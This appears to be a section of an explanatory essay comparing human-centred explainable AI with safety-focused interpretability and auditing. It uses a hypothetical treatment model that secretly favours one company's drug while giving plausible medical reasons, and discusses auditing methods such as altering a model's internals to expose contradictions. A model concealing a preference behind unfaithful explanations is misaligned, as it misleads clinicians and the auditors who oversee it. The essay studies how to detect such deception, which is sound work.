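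### Explanations that satisfy people and misdescribe the model

Safety researchers can make the opposite complaint about HCXAI, that people can be satisfied with an explanation that misdescribes the system, as the nutrition app's users were. The clinician might be satisfied with the treatment model's explanation that it chose company A's drug because of the patient's kidneys, even if the choice was actually based on the brand name.

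HCXAI researchers could make a strong case that, for one patient, the clinician only needs to check whether the reason is medically sound. That check isn't enough for the auditor, because a model that favors company A could give a true medical reason every time.

People who study a model's internals can make the same mistake. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. For example, an auditor who sees no suspicious words in the lens might conclude that the model has no bias toward company A, even though the relevant pattern is in the large part of the model's activity that the lens doesn't read.

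### Attempts to join the two

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, for concepts people could learn. They extracted some that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving these positions.

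This test is much more demanding than asking whether an explanation seems helpful, because some moves in a chess position are better than others. But the study included only four exceptional players, and solving positions chosen to illustrate a concept is easier than using the concept in a game. Testing concepts would be harder in medicine. If the treatment model contained an unfamiliar concept about blood pressure, researchers would need patients' outcomes to find out whether it was knowledge or a quirk of the training data.

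*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model help a user understand it better through conversation, keeping track of what she knows and offering help before she asks. The treatment model might detect that the clinician knows the drug but not how kidney disease affects the dose, and explain only the effect on the dose. At the end it could write a summary for her to check. Nanda is a co-author, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists the proposal under pragmatic interpretability, an approach it estimates has 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

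The proposal includes hypothetical examples but no experiment. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues expect it to be hard to evaluate, because the user's replies shape the explanation and no two conversations will be alike. They also concede that it depends on a cooperative model and is poorly suited to auditing models for deception. For such audits they suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter a model's internals while it explains itself and look for contradictions. An auditor might suppress the internal pattern for company A's name and ask the model to justify its drug recommendation again. If the model named a different drug but gave the same medical reason, the auditor would have grounds to doubt that reason.

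A model's account of itself would be more useful if someone had checked its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts absent from their training. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results. A clinician might therefore get a more reliable answer to "would you still recommend this if her kidneys were healthy?" than to "why did you recommend this?"

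### Division of labor or disagreement

This is mostly a division of labor. The hospital needs both kinds of work, and neither the clinician nor the auditor has the information to do the other's job. The clinician can also learn of the auditor's findings, as the pathologists learned what the engineers knew. Her introduction to the system could usefully include this note: "When two drugs are equally suitable, this model tends to recommend company A's. Make that choice yourself."

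The main disagreement is over explanations that don't match the model's computation. Ehsan and Riedl accept them if people can act on them, while a safety auditor has to treat a plausible but unfaithful explanation as a possible sign of the problem he is looking for. The two fields differ because HCXAI researchers worry that careless designers and manipulative companies will mislead users, while safety researchers also worry that the model itself will. If a model that recommends treatments is merely imperfect, a clinician can learn a good deal by questioning it and checking its answers. But if its training has taught it to conceal a preference, the same conversation could make her more confident in it, so an auditor needs evidence that holds even if the model is deceptive.
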